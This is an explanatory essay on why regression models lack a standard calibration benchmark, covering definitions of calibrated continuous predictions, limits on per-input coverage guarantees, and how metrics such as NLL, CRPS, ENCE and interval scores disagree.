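# Why regression lacks standard uncertainty benchmarks, and what safety-critical uses require of calibrated continuous predictions

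## Regression, uncertainty, and how classifiers are tested

Regression models predict continuous quantities, such as a distance in metres, a volume in millilitres or a patient's blood pressure, while classification models pick a category from a fixed list, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. Both kinds of model can attach an uncertainty to each prediction, but only a comparison with outcomes can show whether that uncertainty is trustworthy. Researchers have a widely shared way of making this comparison for classifiers but not for regression models. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, call the classification metrics well understood and note that there is no common understanding of the regression ones.

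Suppose a car's camera system reports an obstacle at 45 m, and the car needs 40 m to stop. If the true distance is as likely to be above 45 m as below it, the obstacle is probably beyond the stopping point, but we can't tell from the reported distance alone whether the probability is 51% or 99.9%. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, which comes from a European measurement-science project on optical pulse sensors. Their example is a clinician who must decide whether a patient's reading exceeds a treatment limit.

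### Three forms of stated uncertainty

The system can add a standard deviation, σ, and report 45 m with a σ of 3 m. Here σ is the model's estimate of the typical size of its error, in the units of the target. A common way to obtain it is to give the neural network a second output. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) treat the network's original output as the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and train an extra branch to supply σ. Downstream software often needs σ. For example, a Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for tracking a moving object, uses the variance σ² to weight a new measurement against the old ones.

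A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the true value. If the errors are Gaussian, a prediction of 45 m with a σ of 3 m gives a 90% interval from about 40.1 m to 49.9 m.

The fullest form is a predictive distribution, which assigns probability to every possible distance. One can calculate from it whatever a decision requires, such as the chance that the obstacle is nearer than 40 m, which is about 5% in the Gaussian case.

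The three forms are interchangeable only under the Gaussian assumption, where the mean and σ determine the rest of the distribution. For example, they aren't interchangeable when a pixel on the edge of a sign is equally likely to show the sign at 20 m or a wall at 45 m. The mean is 32.5 m, where there is no object, and the σ of 12.5 m doesn't show that there are two possible distances.

An uncertainty estimate in any form helps only if it is reliable. Harris and colleagues give the example of an interval labelled 95% that contains the true value only 80% of the time. A clinician who relies on it is more confident than the evidence allows and misjudges the risk of a wrong decision.

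### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise and missing information in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Fog in front of a camera causes aleatoric uncertainty because the image lacks the detail needed to determine distance, whereas an unfamiliar type of vehicle causes epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a standard introduction, link the growing interest in this distinction to practical applications and their safety requirements. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) lists a poorly chosen network structure, chance effects in training and poor coverage of the training data among the causes of epistemic uncertainty.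 Aleatoric uncertainty can also vary from one input to the next. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues give the example of depth estimation, where rich texture and clear vanishing lines normally yield confident predictions, while a featureless surface should produce a larger σ.

One popular method estimates both parts with an ensemble, a set of *M* networks with the same design but different random starting points. Network *m* outputs a mean μₘ and a standard deviation σₘ, and μ\* is the average of the means. As Harris and colleagues set it out, the total variance then splits in two:

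$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2$$

Disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty, and the average of their own variances represents aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose four networks put the obstacle at 42, 44, 46 and 48 m, each with a σ of 2 m. The disagreement contributes a variance of 5 m² and the average of the networks' own variances contributes 4 m². The total is 9 m², which corresponds to the σ of 3 m around a mean of 45 m.

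*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the common textbook claim that more training data removes epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. It constructs a noise-free case in which no amount of data of the kind met in deployment reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation obtained in a different way removes it. A roughly similar problem arises in driving when a small object nearby looks the same to one camera as a large object far off. More images of the same kind may never show which it is, but one laser measurement would. Harris and colleagues caution that, in practice, popular methods produce aleatoric and epistemic estimates that correlate significantly with each other, so the split is less clean than the formula suggests. In any case, a tester observes only the total error. If the obstacle turns out to be at 41 m, the tester cannot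 tell how much of the 4 m error came from fog and how much from lack of knowledge.

### Checking a classifier's confidence

A classifier normally outputs a probability for each category. It predicts the category with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct.

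Confidence varies continuously, so a test set may contain hardly any two predictions with exactly the same value. Testers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. In each bin they compute the accuracy (the share of predictions that were right) and the average confidence. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and for a calibrated model its points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues took over from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, condenses the diagram into one number:

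$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *M* is the number of bins, |*Bₘ*| is the number of predictions in bin *m*, and *n* is the total number of predictions. If 70 of 100 predictions at 80% confidence are right, the gap in that bin is 0.10. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. With 1,000 predictions in three bins, the calculation might look like this.

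| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 300 | 174 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| **ECE** | | | | | **0.046** |

The bin with the largest gap contributes only modestly to the result because few predictions fall into it. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, which is the largest gap, here 0.10.

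### How classification acquired a common test

Guo and colleagues did much to make ECE the usual measure. They showed that the neural networks of 2017 were badly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. On CIFAR-100, a public collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, mostly from overconfidence, while an old five-layer design had 4.85%. They also proposed a correction called temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number *T* before turning them into probabilities. The tester chooses the *T* that maximizes the likelihood of the true answers in a held-out data set. A *T* above 1 lowers every confidence, and the predicted category never changes. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.26%. A far more flexible correction, with thousands of parameters, overfitted the held-out data and raised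 the ECE to 25.49%. Other researchers could now use the same formula, 15 bins and public images to try to beat a published result.

Those results assumed that test images resemble the training images. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, dropped that assumption and built a shared benchmark for changed conditions. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to images from CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling kept ECE low on mildly distorted images, but its ECE rose markedly as the distortion grew. Ensembles did better on distorted images, and five networks were enough for most of the gain. The team published its code and the models' predictions, so others could run the same comparison without retraining the models.

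Both papers' findings about particular networks are now out of date. By 2021, Vision Transformers, a later family of image models, had proved better calibrated than their predecessors. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found the newer ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT models *under*confident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Temperature scaling still works on those pictures, and cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But under the two most severe levels of distortion, EVA was worse calibrated with temperature scaling than without it.

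Newer classifiers are still tested with the same metric, ECE. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, describe it as the most popular calibration metric, and *Calibration in One Go* (2026) reports it and draws its reliability diagrams with 15 bins. The choice of test images has drawn more criticism. Roschewitz and colleagues object that most studies of changed conditions rely exclusively on artificially distorted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet. They instead use eight data sets with real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or region. Language models are tested in a similar way. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of expert-level questions, prompts each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and reports a calibration error alongside accuracy. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition,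 does the same for eight frontier models.

### What is wrong with ECE

However, ECE's value depends on how predictions are binned. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) explains that using few bins makes the measure coarse, while using many leaves too few predictions in each bin for a steady estimate. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose 88 of 100 predictions made at 82% confidence are right, and 82 of 100 made at 88% confidence are right. In a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the gap is zero. If the bin is split at 85%, each new bin has a gap of 0.06. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) calls ECE a biased estimator whose error depends strongly on the number of bins.

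It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Nixon and colleagues found that the ranking of recalibration methods changed drastically with the choice of calibration measure, but the measures differed in several ways, including the number of bins. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that assign a category to every pixel of an image, reports that rankings stayed the same from 20 to 50 bins. Segmentation produces many predictions per image, which may make its results less sensitive to the number of bins.

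Another fault of ECE is that it usually covers only the probability of the top category, though a doctor may care a good deal about the second or third most likely disease. When Nixon and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet model, its ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error measured separately for each category fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

A low ECE also doesn't prove that the confidences are useful. A proper scoring rule gives its best expected score when the forecaster states the true probabilities, and ECE is not one. If one image in ten contains a pedestrian, a model that answers "10%" to every image is perfectly calibrated but useless to a driver. Ovadia and colleagues describe this problem in general form. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a more extreme case, in which a model that is always wrong and attaches 0% confidence to each answer has a calibration error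 of zero. Roschewitz and colleagues name the Brier score as an alternative. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, is a proper scoring rule and needs no bins. Many papers report it alongside ECE. Classification therefore has an agreed measure, though an imperfect one. The agreement is valuable because separate teams can compare results and critics know exactly what they are criticising.

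### Why the check does not carry over to regression

A class prediction is either right or wrong, so right answers can be counted and their frequency compared with the stated confidence. If a model predicts that an obstacle is 45 m away and the true distance is 46.2 m, the prediction is wrong. Practically every prediction of a continuous quantity is wrong in this way, so accuracy computed as it is for classifiers would be zero for any model. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues state that the comparison of accuracy with confidence does not apply to regression.

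A tester could count every prediction within 2 m of the truth as correct, but the right tolerance depends on the use, and a parking sensor needs a different one from a motorway camera. The tester could instead count how often the true distance falls inside the 90% interval, or check whether the squared errors average σ². Levi and colleagues use squared errors, replacing the classifier's probability of error with the mean squared error. They explicitly oppose an earlier definition based on how often true values fall below each predicted percentile. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another, so testers must first decide which property of the error to compare with the stated uncertainty, and researchers have chosen differently.

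## What it means for a continuous prediction to be calibrated

Definitions of calibration differ mainly in which predictions a tester pools before comparing stated uncertainty with errors. The weakest definition requires the two to match only across the whole test set, while the most demanding requires the uncertainty to be right for each individual input.

### Quantile calibration

The *p*-quantile of a predictive distribution is the value that the target should fall below with probability *p*. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call a model calibrated if true values fall below the predicted quantiles at the stated rates:

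$$P\bigl(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p)\bigr) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Here *X* is the input, *Y* is the true value, and $F_X^{-1}(p)$ is the *p*-quantile of the distribution predicted for that input. For example, 5% of true distances should lie below their predicted 5% quantiles and 95% below their predicted 95% quantiles, which leaves 90% in between. The definition therefore covers intervals at every probability level.

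To check calibration, a tester finds the percentile of each true value in its predictive distribution. If the model predicts 45 m with a Gaussian σ of 3 m and the true distance is 46.2 m, the true value lies at the 66th percentile. Over a test set, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. Statisticians call this percentile the probability integral transform and used it to evaluate forecasts long before neural networks became popular.

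Kuleshov and colleagues also offer a simple correction, which relabels each predicted quantile with the share of true values that fall below it. If only 80% of true values fall below the predicted 95% quantile, it becomes the 80% quantile. Given enough data from the same source, the corrected model always passes the calibration test.

### The objection that random uncertainty passes

Levi and colleagues object that the correction uses only percentages over the whole data set, so it works even if the model's σ is unrelated to its errors.

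They use an artificial example to prove that a model can be perfectly quantile-calibrated even when the widths of its predictions are random. The true values follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each prediction, the model ignores the input and draws a random number *z* from the same distribution. It then predicts a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, centred on 0 and with width |*z*|. The ratio of two independent standard normal numbers follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so the true values fall below every predicted quantile at exactly the stated rate. Software that gave more weight to the model's narrower predictions would be acting on noise.

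The statistics paper *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) had described this weakness twelve years earlier, using a simulation of 10,000 outcomes and four forecasters. Each round drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knew μ and predicted exactly that distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always predicted the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. The other two knew μ but added random distortions to their forecasts. For all four, the outcomes fell nearly evenly across the percentiles of the predicted distributions, so the quantile check could not pick out the ideal forecaster.

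Gneiting and colleagues concluded that, among calibrated forecasters, a user should prefer the sharpest, meaning the one with the narrowest predictive distributions. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster has a σ of 1 and the climatological one a σ of about 1.41, so a user should prefer the ideal forecaster. Kuleshov and colleagues likewise write that a forecast must be sharp as well as calibrated to be useful.

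The rule also handles the Cauchy example. That model's 90% intervals extend an average of about 5.0 on either side of zero. A model that always predicts the standard normal distribution passes the same check with intervals of ±1.645. The objection therefore applies to quantile calibration used alone, which isn't how the statisticians meant it to be used.

Sharpness is useful for comparing models, but Pernot (2023) points out in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* that it has no target value, so it may be of little use for validating a single model. An engineer deciding whether to accept one camera system can't tell from an average interval of ±5 m whether ±2 m was achievable.

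### Variance calibration

Levi and colleagues propose a definition that pools only predictions with the same σ:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu(X)-Y)^2 \,\big|\, \sigma(X)^2=\sigma^2\bigr] = \sigma^2 \quad \text{for all } \sigma$$

If a model is calibrated, its predictions with a σ of 3 m should have an average squared error of 9 m². A model that assigns σ at random fails this test because its average squared error is the same at every σ. In practice, testers bin predictions by σ, as they bin a classifier's predictions by confidence.

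Variance calibration checks the size of the errors but ignores their distribution, so a model can be variance-calibrated without being quantile-calibrated. In the earlier example of a pixel on the edge of a sign, the true distance is either 20 m or 45 m. The prediction of 32.5 m with a σ of 12.5 m is wrong by exactly 12.5 m in both cases, so a model that makes it for every such pixel is perfectly variance-calibrated. If software treats the prediction as Gaussian, the 50% interval runs from about 24 m to 41 m and never contains the true distance.

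A model can also pass by giving every prediction the same σ, if that σ matches the overall error. Levi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that testers also report how much σ varies.

### Distribution calibration

Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, pool only cases in which the model predicts the same distribution *s*:

$$p(Y=y \mid S=s) = s(y) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } y$$

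Suppose a model predicts a Gaussian with a mean of 45 m and a σ of 3 m on 1,000 occasions. If the model is calibrated, the 1,000 true distances should follow that distribution. This is close to the definition for classifiers, which is also based on all cases with the same output.

Distribution calibration implies quantile calibration. Within each set of identical predictions, a share *p* of true values lies below the predicted *p*-quantile, so the same share lies below it across the whole test set. Distribution calibration also implies variance calibration, because the true values in each set have the predicted mean and variance. Neither quantile calibration nor variance calibration implies distribution calibration.

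Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call the same idea auto-calibration and describe it as the strongest form of calibration that a tester can define from predictions and outcomes alone. It is very hard to check. Song and colleagues note that each predicted pair of mean and σ normally has just one true value, so their recalibration method has to borrow data from similar predictions.

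The problem is much smaller when the outcome is yes or no. The prediction is then a single probability, and Resin and colleagues show that many of the weaker definitions become equivalent to auto-calibration, which *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) calls the universal standard of reliability for such outcomes. With continuous outcomes, the definitions remain distinct, and testers have to choose among the weaker ones that they can check. This is a large part of why regression has no single agreed test. Resin and colleagues warn that a technique can make forecasts look calibrated by one definition but leave them far from auto-calibrated, and they suggest combining checks based on different definitions.

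### Errors that cancel between groups

Even distribution calibration can hide a dangerous error. Suppose half of the obstacles a car meets are vehicles in daylight and half are pedestrians at night. The model gives every prediction a σ of 1 m, so every 90% interval is ±1.645 m. The errors in both groups are Gaussian with mean zero, but their true standard deviations are 0.5 m for vehicles and 1.28 m for pedestrians.

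| Group | Predicted σ | True standard deviation of errors | Coverage of the 90% interval | Mean squared error ÷ σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in daylight | 1 m | 0.5 m | 99.9% | 0.25 |
| Pedestrians at night | 1 m | 1.28 m | 80% | 1.64 |
| All obstacles | 1 m | | 90% | 0.94 |

The average coverage is correct because the intervals cover vehicles too often and pedestrians too rarely, and the two errors cancel. A pedestrian is nearer than the lower end of the interval in about 10% of cases, twice the expected 5%. The variance check barely detects the problem, since there is only one value of σ and the average squared error is close to σ². *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) gives a similar example in which the noise varies with the input but the model's σ doesn't. The model's 68% intervals contain 65% of the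 observations, although they are too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

Checking other quantiles would show that this model is miscalibrated, because its 68% intervals contain 76% of true values. Suppose the model instead predicts, for every obstacle, an equal mixture of the two groups' error distributions. It is then exactly distribution-calibrated, since the errors over all obstacles follow that mixture. Its 90% interval is still ±1.645 m, and coverage for pedestrians is still 80%.

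Choosing the sharpest model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Intervals with 90% coverage in each group would be ±0.82 m for vehicles and ±2.11 m for pedestrians, with an average of ±1.46 m. A second model could give vehicles ±1.09 m, for 97% coverage, and pedestrians ±1.76 m, for 83%. Its average coverage is also 90%, but its average interval is narrower, at ±1.42 m. A tester who picked the narrowest intervals with correct average coverage would choose the second model, which is overconfident about pedestrians. Gneiting and colleagues define three forms of calibration, including quantile calibration, and state that none is strong enough by itself to ensure that a calibrated forecaster's distributions are at least as wide as the ideal forecaster's.

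### Scale, consistency and adaptivity

Pascal Pernot, a computational chemist, separates these problems into three targets. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, divides each error by its own σ to obtain a *z*-score, *Z*. If σ is the right size, the average of *Z*² is about 1. The three targets apply this condition to different sets of predictions:

$$\langle Z^2\rangle \approx 1 \qquad\quad \langle Z^2 \mid \sigma\rangle \approx 1 \ \text{ for every } \sigma \qquad\quad \langle Z^2 \mid x\rangle \approx 1 \ \text{ for every } x$$

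Average calibration has to hold only over the test set as a whole. Consistency has to hold at every level of the predicted uncertainty σ, and is another form of Levi and colleagues' variance calibration. Adaptivity has to hold for every value *x* of the input features, such as lighting or type of obstacle.

An average calibration check is stricter when each error is first divided by its own σ to give *Z*. In his primer on validation, Pernot built a well-calibrated synthetic data set of 5,000 cases and then shuffled the σ values among them. The ratio of the errors' variance to the average σ² was 0.98 both before and after the shuffle. The variance of *Z*, which should also be about 1, rose from 1.02 to 53.8 because some large errors now had a very small σ.

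Consistency doesn't imply adaptivity, because predictions with the same σ can come from very different inputs. In the example above, vehicles and pedestrians share a σ of 1 m, so a consistency check pools them and their errors nearly cancel. Consistency and adaptivity coincide only if σ always rises, or always falls, with the input feature, since each σ then corresponds to a single value of that feature.

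The reverse inference is also unreliable, because a tester can check only a few features of the input. Even if *Z*² averages 1 for pedestrians as a group, σ may be too small for the pedestrians with small values of σ and too large for the rest. Consistency would follow if *Z*² averaged 1 for every complete input, because σ depends only on the input.

Pernot found this kind of failure in a published model that predicts the energy needed to split a molecule into atoms. Its developers had already recalibrated it, and the average *Z*² over 13,885 test molecules was 0.96. The average also stayed close to 1 over most of the range of σ. When Pernot sorted the molecules by mass, however, he found that σ was probably too large for molecules lighter than the most common ones and slightly too small for heavier ones. Mass was only weakly correlated with σ, so checking calibration across the range of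 σ could not reveal this pattern.

*Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* (Kim and Huang, 2026) applies the same three targets to distances predicted from a single camera image, and calls average calibration the scale of σ. The errors of one network, MonoProb, were nearly twice its predicted σ over all pixels and more than three times σ in the nearest depth range. Multiplying every σ by one constant can correct the scale, but predictions for near pixels remain more overconfident than those for pixels at middle distances.

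Testing for adaptivity departs from a long-standing principle in forecasting. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1984 that testers should judge forecasts from the forecasts and outcomes alone. Testers can then compare a human forecaster with a computer model even if the two used different information. Pernot argues that users of a model mainly want its uncertainty to be reliable for their own inputs, which a tester can't establish without looking at those inputs. Someone therefore has to choose the features and collect enough data for each group. Pernot recommends at least 100 cases per group, and for heavy-tailed errors it can take 1,000 to obtain accurate confidence limits on the average *Z*².

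### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Coverage for each individual input is the strictest requirement. For intervals *C*(*X*) with a stated probability of 1 − α, it reads:

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X=x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x$$

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. If the doctor's 95% intervals are correct only on average over patients, they could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Requiring 95% coverage for each input rules this out. Most patients would presumably understand the doctor's 95% in this stricter sense.

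No method can guarantee such coverage with useful intervals without making assumptions about the data. Vovk proved this in 2012, as did Lei and Wasserman in 2014. Barber and colleagues restate the result: any method that guarantees such coverage without such assumptions produces intervals of infinite average length at almost every input, except for inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

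The reason is that a finite data set contains no evidence about most exact inputs. Suppose a method has to give a 90% interval for a new camera image, which almost certainly doesn't appear in the training data. Imagine a second world that is identical except that, for this image and a tiny range of images around it, the true distance is 10,000 m. If the range is small enough, the training data will almost certainly be the same in both worlds, and the method will produce the same interval. Because the guarantee has to hold in both, the interval must contain 10,000 m with a probability of at least 90%. The same argument works for any other number, so the interval must contain every number with a probability of at least 90%, which makes its average length infinite.

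The second world is absurd, and an engineer would readily assume that similar images have similar distances. If the relationship is smooth in this sense, some methods approach correct coverage for each input as the amount of data grows. This guarantee depends on the assumption and holds only in the limit. A particular model may have correct coverage at every input, but no finite set of real data can prove it without such assumptions. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that testers can measure coverage at each input with simulated data, because they know the true function and noise.

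A weaker requirement is correct coverage in every subgroup above a certain size, such as 10% of patients. A trivial way to guarantee 95% coverage in each of these subgroups is to use 99.5% intervals for all patients. Even if every miss falls in one subgroup that makes up 10% of patients, the intervals miss only 5% of that subgroup. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if it must guarantee coverage in every possible subgroup of that size, and they consider the resulting intervals too wide to be satisfactory. How much wider they are depends on the distribution of errors. For Gaussian errors with constant spread, 99.5% intervals are about 43% wider than 95% intervals, while heavy-tailed errors make the difference much larger.

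Weaker guarantees are still possible. Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from past errors, guarantees coverage on average if new data resemble the old. It can also guarantee coverage within each of a fixed list of groups by setting the width separately for each. In the obstacle example, the intervals would be about ±0.82 m for vehicles and ±2.11 m for pedestrians, given enough data on both.

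Barber and colleagues extend this to large families of overlapping groups, such as every set of patients within some distance of a given patient. Their method calculates an interval width for each sufficiently large group that contains the new case and uses the largest. Whether the intervals are useful depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. For groups defined by distance, this is one more than the number of input features. With *n* training cases, no method can do better than the trivial solution if the dimension is 2*n* + 2 or more, at least for a slightly stricter form of the guarantee. An image with a million pixel values gives a dimension of 1,000,001, so 499,000 training images would be too few. If the groups depend on two features, such as predicted distance and brightness, the dimension is 3 and the method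 is practical.

More recent work has not removed the limit. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the impossibility result and describes several lines of research on relaxed versions of coverage for each input. For a safety test, someone therefore has to choose the groups in advance. A guarantee of 90% coverage for pedestrians at night still allows far lower coverage for pedestrians at night in fog.

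## The metrics and why they disagree

Every definition of calibration has at least one metric based on it, and forecasters also use older scores that reward both accuracy and honest uncertainty. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, describe ten metrics in current use for regression. These metrics differ in their units, their range and the flaws they miss, and a tester can often reverse a verdict by switching metrics.

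### Scores for prediction intervals

The simplest metric is the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP), the share of true values that fall inside their predicted intervals. For 90% intervals, it should be close to 90%. PICP doesn't measure the width of the intervals, so a model can reach 100% by predicting that every obstacle is between 0 and 1,000 m away. It also doesn't measure how far missed values lie outside their intervals.

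Khosravi and colleagues proposed the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) in 2011 to take width into account:

$$\text{CWC} = \frac{\text{mean width}}{R}\,\Bigl(1+\mathbb{1}\{\text{PICP}<\lambda\}\,e^{-\eta\,(\text{PICP}-\lambda)}\Bigr)$$

Here *R* is the range of the target values, λ is the nominal coverage, and η is a constant, usually 50. The term 𝟙{PICP < λ} equals 1 if coverage is too low and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better, and the criterion has no units.

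Under this formula, a perfectly calibrated model's coverage will fall just short of λ by chance on about half of all test sets, which at least doubles its CWC. A model that reports a single number, equivalent to a zero-width interval, gets the best possible CWC of 0 even if it never matches the true value.

The interval score handles the same trade-off more gracefully. For an interval from *l* to *u* with a stated probability of 1 − α, it is:

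$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

For a 90% interval, the interval score is the interval's width plus 20 m for every metre by which the true value *y* lies outside it. An interval from 40 m to 50 m therefore scores 10 m if it contains the true distance, and 50 m if the true distance is 38 m. The interval score is a proper scoring rule, but it applies to only one probability level.

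### Scores for predictive distributions

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the true value. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ it is:

$$\text{NLL} = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\bigl(2\pi\sigma^2\bigr)$$

The first term grows when the error is large relative to σ, and the second grows with σ, so misstating the uncertainty doesn't improve a model's score on average. NLL has no natural zero, and its value depends on the units of the target. Expressing the same predictions in centimetres instead of metres adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to every NLL. The differences between models stay the same, but nobody can tell from a single NLL whether a model is good.

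The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(t)-\mathbb{1}\{t\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dt$$

*F*(*t*) is the predicted probability that the target is at most *t*. CRPS has the same units as the target and reduces to the absolute error if the model outputs a single value instead of a distribution. If a model predicts 45 m with a σ of 3 m and the true distance is 51 m, the CRPS is about 4.4 m and the absolute error is 6 m.

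NLL and CRPS are both proper scoring rules, but NLL grows much faster with large errors. Doubling an error from 10σ to 20σ raises the amount it adds to the NLL from 50 to 200, but only about doubles the CRPS. NLL also uses only the predicted density at the true value, whereas CRPS rewards a model for placing probability close to that value.

### Calibration errors

The remaining metrics measure the gap between stated uncertainty and observed errors. Kuleshov and colleagues' calibration score uses quantile calibration. For each of *m* stated probabilities *pⱼ*, the tester finds the share $\hat p_j$ of true values below the corresponding predicted quantile, then adds up the squared differences, with optional weights *wⱼ*:

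$$\text{Calibration score} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,(p_j-\hat p_j)^2$$

A perfect score of zero is possible even with random values of σ, as in Levi and colleagues' example.

The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) comes from Levi and colleagues and uses variance calibration. The tester sorts predictions into *B* bins by σ. In each bin, RMV is the square root of the average σ², and RMSE is the root mean squared error:

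$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{\lvert \text{RMV}_j-\text{RMSE}_j\rvert}{\text{RMV}_j}$$

An ENCE of 0.2 means that the typical error differs from the stated σ by 20% on average. ENCE ignores the shape of the error distribution. The related uncertainty calibration error (UCE) compares the mean squared error with the average σ² without dividing by either, so its unit is square metres and bins with a large σ tend to dominate it.

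The quantile calibration error (QCE) also uses bins of similar σ, but counts how many true values fall inside the interval with stated probability τ:

$$\text{QCE}(\tau) = \sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{\lvert B_j\rvert}{N}\,\bigl\lvert \text{freq}_j-\tau\bigr\rvert$$

Here |*Bⱼ*| is the number of predictions in bin *j*, *N* is the total number of predictions, and freqⱼ is the coverage in the bin. ENCE and QCE capture accuracy only in a narrow sense, although Wibbeke and colleagues list them among the metrics that capture both accuracy and uncertainty. A model with Gaussian errors of 10 m and a σ of 10 m gets a perfect zero on both.

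### The same mistake under each metric

Suppose a model's errors are Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. The table gives the expected value of each metric when the predicted σ is 0.5 m, 1 m (the correct value) or 2 m. The intervals are 90% intervals, CWC is calculated for targets with a range of 100 m, and the calibration score uses the nine probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Metric | Correct σ (1 m) | Halved σ (0.5 m) | Doubled σ (2 m) | What the metric ignores |
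|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICP | 90% | 59% | 99.9% | Width, size of misses |
| CWC | 0.033 | 92,000 | 0.066 | Size of misses, other probability levels |
| Interval score | 4.13 m | 6.27 m | 6.58 m | Other probability levels |
| NLL | 1.42 | 2.23 | 1.74 | Probability close to the true value |
| CRPS | 0.564 m | 0.610 m | 0.656 m | Nothing entirely, but it reacts weakly to σ |
| Calibration score | 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 | Whether σ tracks the errors, accuracy |
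| ENCE | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Shape of the distribution, accuracy |
| QCE at 90% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.10 | Size of misses, other levels, accuracy |

Every metric is best for the correct σ, but the metrics differ on whether halving or doubling σ is worse. PICP, CWC, NLL, ENCE and QCE are worse for the halved σ, while the interval score, CRPS and the calibration score are worse for the doubled one. UCE is also much worse for the doubled σ, at 3 m² compared with 0.75 m² for the halved one. For a car that has to stop in time, the halved σ is surely more dangerous because it makes the predictions overconfident.

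The metrics also differ in how much the halved σ affects them. NLL worsens by 0.81, a difference that is easy to see when comparing two models on the same data. CRPS rises by only 8%, the same increase that slightly larger errors would cause if σ were correct. A ranking metric, such as the rank correlation between σ and the absolute error, doesn't change, because halving every σ leaves their order intact.

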